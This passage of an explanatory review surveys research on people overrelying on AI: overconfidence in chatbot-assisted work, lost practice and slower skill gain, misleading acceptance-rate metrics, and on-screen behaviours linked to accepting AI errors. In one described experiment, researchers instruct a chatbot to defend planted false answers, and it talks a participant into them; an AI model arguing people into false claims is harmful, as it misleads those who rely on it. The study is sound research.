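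Participants got 13.0 problems right on average but thought they had got 16.5. An earlier sample of people working without AI averaged 9.5, so the AI seems to have helped a good deal, though less than participants believed. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, but participants estimated that it would have solved nearly 18. They may have overrated their own results largely because they overrated the AI's.

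Their confidence in an answer was also a weak indicator of whether it was right. On a 100-point scale, it averaged 82 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. They were more confident in a right answer than in one of their own wrong answers only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Someone who rechecked only their doubtful answers would have missed many of the errors.

Most participants said they relied heavily on ChatGPT, typically pasting in the problem and accepting the answer. In a second experiment, Fernandes and colleagues offered extra pay for accurate self-assessment. People still overestimated their scores, according to *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, an account from the Finnish research institute HIIT. Lack of motivation is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

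Other research has not always found this overconfidence. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test and guessed too low on average in every condition, by 0.93 questions without AI and 0.53 with AI alone. Ballotti did not observe the earlier overconfidence either in *AI Assistance and Metacognitive Calibration*, a thesis on learning with AI. Both are studies of learning, and people may judge what they have learned differently from work they have just finished with a chatbot. The evidence from Fernandes and colleagues is strongest for judgements of just-finished work on one sort of puzzle.

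Results from Colombatto and colleagues suggest that advice from an AI also makes unsure people slightly more confident in themselves, a narrower finding than their claim that it raises people's self-confidence. After people planned an event, their average self-confidence was the same whether or not they had seen the advice. Among those who had seen it, self-confidence depended less on how confident they had been at the start, which implies a small rise for people who began unsure and a small fall for those who began sure. The effect had gone by the time they planned another event without help.

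Unsure people also rely on the AI more. In an earlier experiment by Colombatto and colleagues, 200 people could choose whether to see the advice, and those with less confidence in their own planning asked for it more often and followed it more closely. If novices are usually unsure, the people who copy most may also be the ones whose confidence rises. However, the experiment measured confidence, and some unsure people will have been good planners.

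### Why AI literacy and general ability don't solve it

In the logic experiment, participants who reported more technical understanding of AI were more confident and slightly less accurate about their own scores. The correlation was weak (0.21) and can't show that learning about AI causes overconfidence. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, therefore overstates the result when quoted by HIIT as saying that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". Two other parts of the AI literacy questionnaire, on appraising AI critically and on using it in practice, had no clear link with how accurately participants judged their scores.

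Two of the novice engineers who seemed to be heavy users of language models were among those who let ChatGPT lead, apparently because they trusted it. In the trial of physicians with 20 hours of AI training, planted errors also lowered scores. People can learn from general lessons about AI that errors occur, but not which line of a particular notebook is wrong.

General ability did not protect people in the logic experiment either. People who do badly on ordinary tests tend to overrate themselves most, a pattern psychologists call the Dunning-Kruger effect. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* recounts that, in the original 1999 research, students in the bottom quarter placed themselves at the 62nd percentile. When Fernandes and colleagues modelled their results, the effect disappeared when people used AI, and people at all levels were about equally overconfident.

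In the raw scores, however, the lowest-scoring group overestimated by 4.5 problems and the highest-scoring group by only 1.7. Some gap like this appears whenever people are grouped by a score that depends partly on luck, and the statistical model is meant to correct for that. Using ChatGPT also narrowed the range of scores, which left little difference in ability to compare. The study is good evidence that able people can be overconfident when they work with AI, but weaker evidence that ability makes no difference.

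### Why experience doesn't correct the mistake

People might learn from experience how far to trust an AI, but a novice's experience leaves out most of the errors. Suppose that 5% of an AI's answers are wrong, that a novice catches one error in five and that an expert catches four in five. If both take every answer they didn't question to be right, the reliability they see is

apparent reliability = 1 − (error rate × share of errors caught)

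| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers per 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Errors caught | 1 | 4 |
| Errors accepted | 4 | 1 |
| Apparent reliability | 99% | 96% |
| Apparent reliability if 20 per 100 were wrong | 96% | 84% |

The novice has accepted four times as many errors as the expert, yet thinks the AI is more reliable. An 80% accurate AI would look as reliable to the novice as the 95% accurate one looks to the expert. This overestimate also takes longer to correct. After 50 answers from the 95% accurate AI, the novice has about a 60% chance of having noticed no errors, compared with about 13% for the expert.

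The novice's catch rate is realistic for some tasks, since the inexperienced radiologists in the mammogram study correctly rated about one in five of the scans with a wrong suggestion. The expert's catch rate is generous, since the most experienced radiologists were right on fewer than half of those scans. At that rate, the AI would look nearly 98% reliable to them. Experience with the AI can therefore mislead experts about its reliability too, though less badly than it misleads novices.

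The calculation leaves out errors that nobody catches at the time but that come to light later, as when a program crashes or a court rejects an invented citation. Even a novice can learn from these. John and colleagues surveyed 380 law students in India and found that those who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had come across none. They interpreted this as students becoming more careful after a bad experience, but the reverse is equally possible, because students who check more citations will find more fabricated ones.

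## Does relying on AI keep novices from gaining the skill to check it?

Novices who let an AI do the work usually learn less than people who do it themselves, but novices who ask it for explanations often learn roughly as much. Most of the experiments behind these findings last about an hour or less and test people immediately afterwards, so they are better evidence of what people fail to learn in one session than of lasting skill loss.

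Overreliance could reinforce itself. A novice who relies on AI gets less practice, so they may be worse at catching its errors and have little choice but to rely on it again. The evidence that AI displaces practice is much stronger than the evidence that people then miss more errors or rely on AI more.

### Learning a programming tool with and without AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to write two small programs with Trio, a Python library for running several jobs at once. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, but none had used Trio, so all were novices at this task. Everyone had up to 35 minutes, written instructions and web search. Half, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant (GPT-4o) that could write both programs in full. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

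The programmers with AI averaged about 50% on the quiz, compared with about 67% for the others. With 26 people in each group, the true gap could be from about 4 to 27 percentage points. The AI didn't save significant time on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing their questions. It did help people finish, since four of the 26 without AI ran out of time on the second program and nobody with AI did.

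The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which asked people to find and diagnose faults in code and were the part of the quiz closest to catching an AI's mistakes. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI did better because they had made more errors of their own and had to fix them. The median programmer without AI hit three errors, compared with one for the median programmer with AI. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown, so it needs confirming.

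They also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the people with AI into six patterns of use.

| How people used the AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check the code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
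| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The twelve people who asked about concepts or wanted explanations averaged 69%, about the same as the programmers without AI, while the other twelve averaged 33%. Those who kept asking the AI to fix or check the code were the slowest and learned the least, probably because they got little practice at finding faults themselves. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference.

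These patterns don't prove that asking for explanations protects learning, because people chose how to use the assistant. Some of the low scorers might have learned little even without AI. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% is an average of two people.

Coding agents require less of the user than the assistant Shen and Tamkin tested. The researchers expect agents to harm learning more, but they did not test one.

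Students also seem to practise less when AI is available. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses data from an online maths platform to compare problems that are easy to type into a chatbot with problems that are not. After generative AI became available, students finished the easily typed problems faster, but only when nobody was supervising them. They later did worse on that kind of problem in supervised tests. The researchers inferred AI use from this pattern and did not observe it, but it is hard to think of another reason why the change would disappear under supervision.

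### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether brief use of AI affects what people do afterward. In three experiments, the researchers gave 1,222 people in the United States a series of fraction or reading problems. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar. For the fraction problems, the assistant had been given each solution and would provide it to anyone who typed "answer?". After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. People could skip any problem without penalty.

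| Last three problems | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the original fractions experiment is probably too large. To exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions, Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But weak participants with AI could pass that test by asking for the answers. In all, the researchers excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it.

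They fixed this in the repeat experiment by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The gap in solved problems shrank to 6 points, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. Skipped problems count as unsolved, so extra skipping could explain at most half of the 6 points.

In the repeat, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification and 77% for the group without AI. This resembles the pattern among the programmers. However, those who had the AI and said they didn't use it solved 89%. Having an AI they didn't use can't have taught them fractions, so part of the difference between these groups must come from who chose to ask for answers. The pretest showed no significant differences between the groups, but it had only three easy problems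 and could well have missed real differences.

It's also unclear why people skipped problems. Pay did not depend on right answers, and people who had just lost a useful tool may have been annoyed or bored. In the later experiments, Liu and colleagues gave the comparison group a sidebar that also disappeared, but it held only old solutions or general tips, so losing it was not equivalent to losing the AI. They did not test anyone hours or days later, and they say it is unknown how long the effect lasts.

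### An open chatbot and a guided tutor

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a longer experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils. The pupils attended four 90-minute maths sessions in Turkey in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised with an open GPT-4 chatbot much like ChatGPT. Others used a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints but withheld the answer. A third group had only their books and notes.

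Pupils with the open chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those without AI, but 17% lower on the exam, where nobody could use AI. These are relative changes, so if pupils without AI averaged 60 marks on the exam, those who had used the chatbot would have averaged about 50. Bastani and colleagues say pupils used the open chatbot as a "crutch".

KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that the guided tutor raised practice scores by 127%, but the pupils who used it only matched the group without AI in the exam. The tutor largely removed the harm but did not produce extra learning. Practice scores alone would have made both tools look like a great success. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes the same problem with logic puzzles, where people's performance with AI overstated how well they did afterwards without it.

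Several chatbots now offer learning modes, but holding back answers doesn't always help. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a Stanford University review from the AI Hub for Education, Walker, Fesler and colleagues describe an experiment with 199 US college students. Students who got the right answer and an explanation at once did better on the later test than those whose chatbot began with encouragement and hints. One possible reason is that this chatbot wrote its own hints, whereas the Turkish tutor's hints drew on guidance from teachers.

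### When novices do learn from AI

The best evidence that novices can pick up skill from AI at work comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 agents who answered questions about business software by chat. An AI built on GPT-3 suggested replies, which the agents could send, edit or ignore. On average, agents with the AI resolved 15% more issues per hour. The least skilled improved by 36%, and agents with two months' experience who had the AI did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

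Those gains could have come from copying good suggestions without learning anything, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at how agents performed during system outages. Agents who had been using the AI still finished chats 15% to 25% faster than before they had it. The benefit was slight after one month of use but clear after three, as one would expect if the agents were gradually learning. The benefit appeared only among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the beginning.

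The outage data measure only how long chats lasted, not whether customers got the right answer, and agents may have replied faster by taking less care. Outages were also rare, which makes the estimates imprecise, and customers may have brought different problems during them. The result is still good reason to doubt that relying on AI always prevents learning. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, likewise found that customer ratings rose most for the lowest-rated agents, but it leaves the question of learning to future work.

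Support agents who followed the AI closely learned more, while programmers who did so learned less. One likely reason is that the agents got more feedback. An agent who sends a suggested reply sees how the customer reacts and then meets a similar problem later that day, while someone who pastes in a correct program sees it run once and moves on. The agents also had months to learn, and much of their skill lies in good phrasing, which people can pick up by reading examples.

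In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), 132 adults worked out the correct order of six objects from written clues. They worked alone for 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes in which some could ask an AI to reveal positions, and then alone for another 8 minutes. The AI was always right, and it revealed three positions per request to some people and one to others.

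Most people got better at the puzzles. Those whose AI revealed three positions did about as well at the end as those who never had AI. People shown only one position did somewhat worse, though the evidence for a difference was weak (p = 0.08). The single hint seems to have interrupted their thinking without saving them much work.

How often people asked for help mattered more. Wu and colleagues matched each AI user with a non-user who had started at a similar level. People who had asked for help on more than 40% of the puzzles later placed 4.15 of the six objects correctly, compared with 4.99 for their matches, and took about 37 seconds longer per puzzle. Lighter users did at least as well as their matches. Matching people by starting score can't rule out other differences, such as motivation, so heavy users may have done worse partly for reasons other than their AI use.

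Wu and colleagues also report that the more generous AI widened the gap between strong and weak starters. In the final phase, strong starters in that group got 5.19 objects right per minute and weak starters 2.63, compared with 4.82 and 3.36 without AI. The change is large, but each average comes from only about 20 people, and Wu and colleagues tested the gap within each group but did not directly test whether one gap was larger than the other. If the result holds up, the more generous AI would hurt the weak starters, who have the most to learn.

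Chatbots can also help people learn facts and concepts. In an experiment described by Walker and colleagues, 211 US undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical topic and wrote an essay about it. Those who used AI knew more than those who used traditional resources, both immediately and a week later. The gains lasted better for students who mainly asked the AI for explanations than for those who mainly asked for drafts, though here too the students chose how to use it.

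### From less skill to missed errors and more reliance

Reliance on AI can reinforce itself in this way only if people who have learned less are also worse at catching AI errors. That is plausible, since novices often miss mistakes because they don't know what to look for, but few researchers have tested it. Most have instead measured whether people could do the task alone. In the puzzle experiment the AI made no errors to catch, and in the fractions experiments it had the right answers in advance. The programmers' debugging questions come closer to testing this, but they did not involve reviewing an AI's work.

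*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) summarises a more direct test by Rani and colleagues, who had people judge, over four weeks, whether claims were true. People were more accurate while the AI was helping, but their accuracy before getting help in each session did not detectably improve. Their accuracy on new claims straight after using the AI fell from week to week. The study had no comparison group working without AI, so boredom or harder claims could explain the fall.

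In the loop's last step, less skill leads back to more reliance. People with less skill rely on AI more. In the puzzle experiment, among people who had the more generous AI, weak starters asked for help on 37% of puzzles and strong starters on 22%. But the weak starters were weak before they used the AI, so the comparison doesn't show that failing to gain skill because of AI leads to more reliance later.

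Reliance tends to grow with use. The most sceptical support agents at first followed fewer than 20% of the AI's suggestions, but raised that rate by more than half within five months. Much of this increase may have been sensible, because the suggestions helped most of these agents. But the most skilled agents also followed the AI more over time, even though it slightly lowered the quality of their chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that some agents may have relied on it too much.

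Liu and colleagues suggest that reliance might also grow because people get used to an AI finishing a task in seconds. Doing the task unaided then feels like more effort than it used to, which makes handing over the next one more attractive. They did not test this explanation. It could add to the problem that novices see few of the AI's errors and so overestimate its reliability. Nobody appears to have followed the same novices long enough to observe the whole loop.

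### Skill lost or skill never gained?

A drop in performance when the AI disappears is easily mistaken for a loss of skill. Trattner separates two quantities:

Tool-removal cost = score with the AI − score without it, for people with the same practice behind them

Epistemic transfer effect = later unaided score after practice with AI − later unaided score after some other practice

Suppose novices who practised with AI score 90% on a later test with it and 70% without it, while novices who practised alone score 65% on the same test without it. The AI group's tool-removal cost is 20 points, and the transfer effect is +5 points. The AI group has therefore learned more, and its large drop without the tool may just mean that the tool is good.

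For novices, slower skill gain, or none at all, is a better-supported worry than skill loss. A negative transfer effect doesn't by itself show a loss, which would require people to fall below their own earlier level and stay there. The programmers had no knowledge of Trio to lose, and most of the puzzle solvers improved.

Some of these gaps last at least two days. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students who had used AI for a programming task did better on the task than 26 who had not (89% compared with 69%) but remembered less about it. On a quiz straight afterwards, the AI users scored 41% and the others 53%. Two days later, the scores were 39% and 52%. Both groups forgot at about the same rate, so the AI users were behind because they had taken in less to begin with.

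Evidence over longer periods is weaker. Trattner cites a study by Strömberg and colleagues of 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils over 30 months. After pupils took up AI, their homework marks rose, but their marks in closed-book exams fell and they did worse in entrance exams. The pupils were not assigned AI at random, so the estimate depends on assumptions about how early adopters differed from later ones. Trattner also cites a study of colonoscopies in several hospitals. Doctors working without AI found adenomas, a type of growth, in 28.4% of examinations before their hospitals introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. Of the evidence here, this comes closest to showing an actual loss of skill, but these were trained doctors, and other things may have changed over the same period.

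There is little good causal evidence. The repository that Walker and colleagues searched held 1,686 papers by the end of June 2026, and only 52 met their standard for showing cause and effect. Their screening was strict. Of the 868 papers added since their previous search, 201 were experiments or close substitutes, and they included 32. A language model did the first round of screening, so the review may have missed some good studies. The longest follow-ups that found lasting learning gains took place about a week after the lesson, and Walker and colleagues say it's unknown whether gains last longer. It is also unclear from these studies which students benefit or lose most.

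The economist Deming (2026), in *The education of an AI skeptic*, is more optimistic after reading 75 studies. He counts 49 as broadly positive, 16 as mixed or null and 10 as negative. The share of positive results was nearly the same among studies whose researchers had registered their plans in advance. The count covers many ways of using AI, including feedback and specially built tutors, so it is weak evidence about novices who ask a general chatbot to do their work. Deming thinks that letting AI think and write for students is bad for them. Published summaries can also be misleading. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit that found serious flaws in this research.

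### What can a novice reasonably leave unlearned?

Failing to learn a skill matters only if the person will need it, and people have always relied on tools in place of some skills. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention research in which people following GPS directions learned less about their surroundings than people using a map. That is a reasonable tradeoff for most drivers, because a wrong turn is usually obvious and easy to fix.

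The same reasoning applies to much AI help. Someone who needs one spreadsheet formula for a household budget can compare the total with a bank statement without learning how the formula works. A shop owner can have an AI resize the pictures on a website and see whether they look right. Both can check the result without being able to produce it. Shen and Tamkin made a similar judgement when they left code-writing questions out of their quiz. They argue that a programmer can look up forgotten syntax in seconds but still has to understand what a program does and why it fails.

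It's riskier to skip learning a skill when only someone who has it could notice a mistake. The designer who accepted the flawed attrition model didn't need to become a data scientist, but somebody who understood such models had to check it before anyone used it. If the novice is supposed to become someone who can make such checks, as a junior analyst or a medical student is, handing the practice to AI defeats the purpose of the work.

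Skills that support other skills are also worth learning even when a machine does them better. A calculator can add fractions, but Liu and colleagues point out that pupils who don't understand fractions will struggle with algebra. Adults can often judge what they will need later, but children and new trainees may not know enough about the subject to tell which parts they can safely skip.

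## Which on-screen actions go with overreliance?

In the most detailed study so far, people who left more of an AI's mistakes in their work tended to paste long passages without editing them, or to go back to the chatbot for each small step. People who left fewer mistakes often read the task before asking for anything. These links come from one laboratory study and are fairly uncertain, but they are more informative than the figures most product teams collect, which look much the same whether the AI is right or users are missing its errors.

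### Why the usual measures mislead

A product's acceptance rate is the share of AI suggestions that users accept. GitHub's *About Copilot usage metrics*, the documentation for a popular coding assistant, treats a high rate as a sign that suggestions are relevant and useful. That is reasonable only if users can tell good suggestions from bad ones, because otherwise the rate hardly changes when the AI gets worse.

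The untrained participants in the tutoring experiment, for example, went along with 89% of the AI's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Suppose they kept those habits while the AI's accuracy fell from 80% to 60%:

Acceptance at 80% accuracy = 0.8 × 89% + 0.2 × 80% ≈ 87%

Acceptance at 60% accuracy = 0.6 × 89% + 0.4 × 80% ≈ 85%

The acceptance rate drops by only two points, which a product team could easily dismiss as noise, but the number of accepted errors doubles from 16 to 32 per 100 answers.

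The acceptance rate also reflects habit. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026), developers who had accepted a larger share of past suggestions were more likely to accept new ones. A difference between two users' rates may therefore reflect the users more than the suggestions they saw.

Accepting a suggestion doesn't always mean using it. In *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) tracked more than 1,100 developers and found that within 15 minutes they abandoned 31% of the AI code suggestions they had accepted. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), every developer questioned said they needed to modify AI-generated code.

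Users seem more likely to keep accepted prose than accepted code. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (Davalos and Zhang, 2026), an analysis of editing records from earlier studies, found that writers kept 93% of the characters an AI had inserted, while programmers kept 14% of accepted suggestions intact. This may be because faulty code often fails when it runs, while a false sentence produces no error message. The suggestions to writers were also short, and writers may have kept them because they were good.

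Speed can also be a poor sign of overreliance. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) describes an experiment in which people answered questions using either an ordinary search engine or one built on a language model. Completion times varied less among those using the language model, but accuracy varied more, so completion times alone would have given little reason to suspect a problem. Most of the people who made any mistake made one on a question the researchers had designed to be difficult.

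A novice who misses an error has no reason to give the reply a lower satisfaction rating, and may rate it highly for being quick and clear. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which people rating AI responses often preferred confident-sounding ones, whether or not they were correct. Besides satisfaction, they recommend recording how much users edit the AI's output, whether they open its sources and what they ask next.

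### Three tasks with planted mistakes

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, tested whether actions like these go with accepting a chatbot's errors. They presented the study at CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers. The 77 participants came from two universities and averaged 22 years old. They worked in a browser, with the task on one side and a chatbot based on GPT-4 on the other. The researchers planted mistakes in the chatbot's answers and instructed it to stand by them if challenged.

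In the first task, a survival quiz, participants ranked 15 items by how useful they would be on the moon or in a desert. They used the chatbot for one scenario but not the other. For the moon, the chatbot ranked a box of matches third and water thirteenth. Experts ranked water second and matches last, because matches can't burn there without oxygen.

Liu and colleagues measured how many places, on average, each person's ranking was from the experts' ranking. They subtracted the result without the chatbot from the result with it, then rescaled the differences from 0 to 1. Suppose someone was 3 places off alone and 5 places off with the chatbot, a difference of 2. If differences across the group ran from −1 to 4, that person's overreliance score would be

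(2 − (−1)) ÷ (4 − (−1)) = 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6

A score of 0 therefore means that a person had the smallest difference in the group, but they may still have accepted some bad advice. The score also includes ordinary variation, because each person faced one scenario with the chatbot and a different one without it.

In the second task, participants summarised a 700-word article about sneezing. The chatbot's summary contained 11 altered facts, such as the claim that sneezing flushes out cells, where the article said particulates. The score was the share of the 11 that remained in the participant's summary, so someone who kept four scored 36%.

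The third task was to plan a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot's suggestions included 20 mistakes that participants could check online, such as wrong admission prices and attractions that were not in the city. GPT-4 counted how many remained in each plan. In this task and the summary, shorter answers had less room for mistakes, so a low score could reflect a short answer instead of careful checking.

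### From clicks to patterns

A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, deleting, copying, pasting, mouse movements and pauses longer than three seconds. After removing incomplete records, Liu and colleagues had logs from 62 people for the quiz, 70 for the summary and 60 for the trip.

The researchers cut each session into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds, with a new window starting every second. They described each action in a window with 37 numbers covering what the person did, when, on which page and with what details, such as the length of the pasted text. A neural network then compressed the whole window into 64 numbers. The researchers trained the network to rebuild the original sequence from those 64 numbers, so the numbers had to retain the main features of what the person had done.

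Windows that contain similar behaviour end up with similar numbers, and a clustering program sorted them into 154 clusters. The researchers gave each window its user's overreliance score for the whole task, so they could check whether a type of behaviour was more common among people with high or low scores.

Liu and colleagues first removed unstable clusters. They kept a cluster only if its average score was similar in the data used to form it and in separate test data, and if the two sets of scores did not differ significantly. This left 54 clusters. In 18 of these, scores were significantly higher or lower than in the other windows of the same length from the same task. They then compared typical sequences from the clusters with participants' accounts of how they had worked.

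### Five patterns

In the trip task, people in the high-overreliance clusters copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often taking a whole paragraph and leaving it unedited. People in the low-overreliance clusters pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes typed or deleted something right afterwards.

*Rough or precise editing.* When summarizing articles, people with high scores scrolled quickly to an obvious place, such as the start of the article or the answer box, and copied or pasted a long block there. People with low scores clicked into particular parts of the text and changed them. One high-scoring participant asked the chatbot for a summary and, after a rough review, found it "basically consistent with the article".

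In the quiz, seven people in one high-overreliance cluster switched between the chatbot and their ranking three or four times in ten seconds. They seemed to be copying the ranking one item at a time. Seventeen people in a low-overreliance cluster scrolled through the chatbot's reply, then placed several items without returning to it. One low-scoring participant asked the chatbot what conditions on the moon were like and how each item could be used, then used that information to work out the ranking themselves.

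*Reading the task first.* In both the summary and trip tasks, some people scrolled through the instructions or article soon after starting, typically at around 16 or 17 seconds, with pauses that suggest reading. This behaviour never appeared in a high-overreliance cluster, though in the summary task it also appeared in some clusters with about average scores. Some participants with low overreliance scores said they already had an outline or idea in mind before turning to the chatbot. That fits the earlier evidence that people notice an AI's mistakes more easily when they have their own answer to compare. The people who read first may also have been more careful in general, so the result doesn't show that making everyone read first would help.

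*Hesitating before asking.* Nine quiz participants paused for a long time on the task page, then typed and deleted text in the chat. This pattern appeared only in high-overreliance clusters. Many of the questions they typed were sensible, such as "But there is no air on the moon?", a correct objection to taking matches. Another participant disagreed with the chatbot, discussed the reasons with it and reported that "it convinced me".

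Liu and colleagues interpret this hesitation as people sensing a problem but failing to act on it, such as by consulting another source. However, people had little chance to act, because the quiz did not allow outside information and the chatbot had instructions to defend its false ranking. A follow-up question could produce only another argument for the wrong answer. With a chatbot that admits mistakes, or with a search engine available, the same hesitation might lead people to the right answer. The finding does show that doubt offers little protection when people can check an answer only by asking the AI that gave it.

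### How far can these patterns be trusted?

The main weakness is that every window gets the score for the whole task. If someone carefully checks the first half of an itinerary and then pastes the rest without reading it, the windows from both halves get the same score. The patterns therefore describe what high-scoring people tended to do at some point in the task, but they don't identify when someone accepted an error.

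The overlapping windows also make the data look more plentiful than they are. A full 15-minute task yields more than 800 windows of each length for every participant, and neighbouring windows contain nearly the same actions. If the statistical tests treated these windows as independent, they would have produced significant results too easily. Some clusters came from only seven or nine people, and four of the five patterns appeared in only one task. Frequent switching went with overreliance in the quiz, for instance, but it may not when someone is planning a trip.

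Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the 15-minute limit may have led people to paste and skim. The participants were mostly young, the stakes were low and GPT-4 is now an old model. The researchers asked people how well they knew each subject but did not compare the behaviour of novices and experts. It is therefore unknown whether an expert who pastes six times a minute accepts as many errors as a novice who does.

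The researchers also did not build a working detector, saying they had too little data for a predictive model. Their suggestions for live warnings are untested. Many people now use AI agents, which leave fewer on-screen actions to track. The designer who accepted the flawed attrition model sent the agent only two prompts, so there was almost no copying or pasting to record.

### What happens after the paste

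A newer study, *TraceMind* (Mei, Cai and colleagues, 2026), suggests that what people do after copying is more informative than the copying itself. In the study, 62 people used GPT-5.4 to write a public notice, such as a lecture announcement or an advert for a roommate, then answered four-option multiple-choice questions about details in their own finished drafts. They got 74% of the 1,187 questions right. Some correct answers must have been lucky guesses, so participants had probably failed to take in around 30% of the details tested.

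People knew 73.7% of the details they had copied word for word and 74.5% of those that entered the draft in different words. The gap was wider for later editing. They knew 68% of the details they never edited after adding them, compared with 79% of those they revised repeatedly. This may be because editing makes people reread the text, or because they edit the parts they already care about.

Simple activity measures did not predict what people knew very well. A model that Mei and colleagues built from viewing time, clicks, pastes and similar measures ranked a detail the person knew above one they didn't 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their full system did so 81% of the time. It tracked each piece of information from the chat into the draft and recorded whether the person later returned to it, which an ordinary product log may not capture.

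Participants' confidence was generally a good guide to whether they were right, but they were highly confident in a third of their wrong answers. They had gone back to the detail in the draft in 43% of those cases, compared with 57% when they were confident and right. A log could therefore reveal some gaps that a user would not report.

Mei and colleagues measured whether people knew what their text said, not whether they knew it was true. Someone could remember the starting time in an announcement without noticing that the AI had invented it. But a person who doesn't know that the announcement gives a starting time is unlikely to check it.

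The easiest behaviour to spot in an editing log is inserting a nearly complete piece of work all at once. Davalos and Zhang simulated writers who pasted 90% to 98% of a document and then made small edits. The largest burst of new text in these sessions was typically 1,477 characters, compared with 167 in real sessions where writers used AI suggestions. A computer model told the simulated sessions from real ones almost perfectly, but the researchers had made this easier by defining the simulated behaviour by its large pastes.

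The same model had trouble telling ordinary AI use from little or no use. Davalos and Zhang see this as an advantage, since students who use AI as permitted should not come under suspicion. But this also means that someone who accepts false statements from the AI one sentence at a time looks much like any other writer.

### How close is the text to the AI's?

Another approach is to measure how far a person's writing moves towards what the AI wrote. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in their FAccT conference paper *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, tested this with 47 people recruited online. Participants read an O. Henry short story about two friends who had agreed to meet after 20 years. One task was to assess whether one friend had been wise to keep the appointment, and the other was to rewrite the ending from the other friend's point of view. Each person saw an AI suggestion for one of the two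 tasks.

Any two answers about the same story will share some words and ideas, so Welzel and Vincent compared every answer with the AI's suggestion, including answers from people who had never seen it. The table shows the average scores for the first task, where the AI offered a complete answer. A higher score means a closer match.

| What the measure compares | Did not see the AI's answer | Saw the AI's answer |
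|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 0.104 | 0.128 |
| Words together with their grammatical roles | 0.035 | 0.061 |
| Overall meaning | 0.670 | 0.707 |
| Positive or negative tone | 0.070 | 0.147 |

The differences in shared words, grammatical structure and tone were statistically significant, but the difference in meaning was not. Jaccard similarity, the measure of shared words, is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. If the person and the AI each used 100 distinct words, a rise from 0.104 to 0.128 would mean they shared about 23 words instead of 19. This influence is real but modest, and far less than copying would produce.

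In the rewriting task, the AI gave only an outline, and people moved significantly closer to it on only one measure, tone. Welzel and Vincent think outlines may leave writers more freedom than complete answers. But the two tasks also required different types of writing, so the study can't separate the effect of the outline from that of the type of writing.

Welzel and Vincent measured movement towards the AI's text, which they call "adoption" and distinguish from overreliance. The researchers had checked that the suggestions contained no errors, so the participants had none to accept.

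The sneezing article shows why similarity is a poor test of whether someone caught a mistake. A participant who noticed the error could change only "cells" back to "particulates", leaving the sentence almost identical to the AI's. Another could rewrite the whole sentence in their own words and keep the false claim. Judged by similarity, the first participant would look more reliant on the AI than the second, despite having corrected the error.

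Welzel and Vincent also built a writing tool that showed these scores as people wrote. Users pasted in any AI text they had consulted, and bars beside the draft rose or fell as their writing became more or less like that text. Four university students tried the tool while writing three paragraphs on a topic of their choice.

The students mostly found the bars helpful, but they drew different conclusions from them. One tried to make the bars go down, another was reassured to find less overlap than expected, and a third decided there was room to use the AI more. The bars showed how much their text resembled the AI's, but not how much resemblance was appropriate. With four users and no comparison group, the trial can't show whether the tool changed how much people relied on AI. It also didn't test whether they noticed more mistakes, and a user who paraphrases just to lower the bars may be no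 more likely to notice them.

### Signals and innocent explanations

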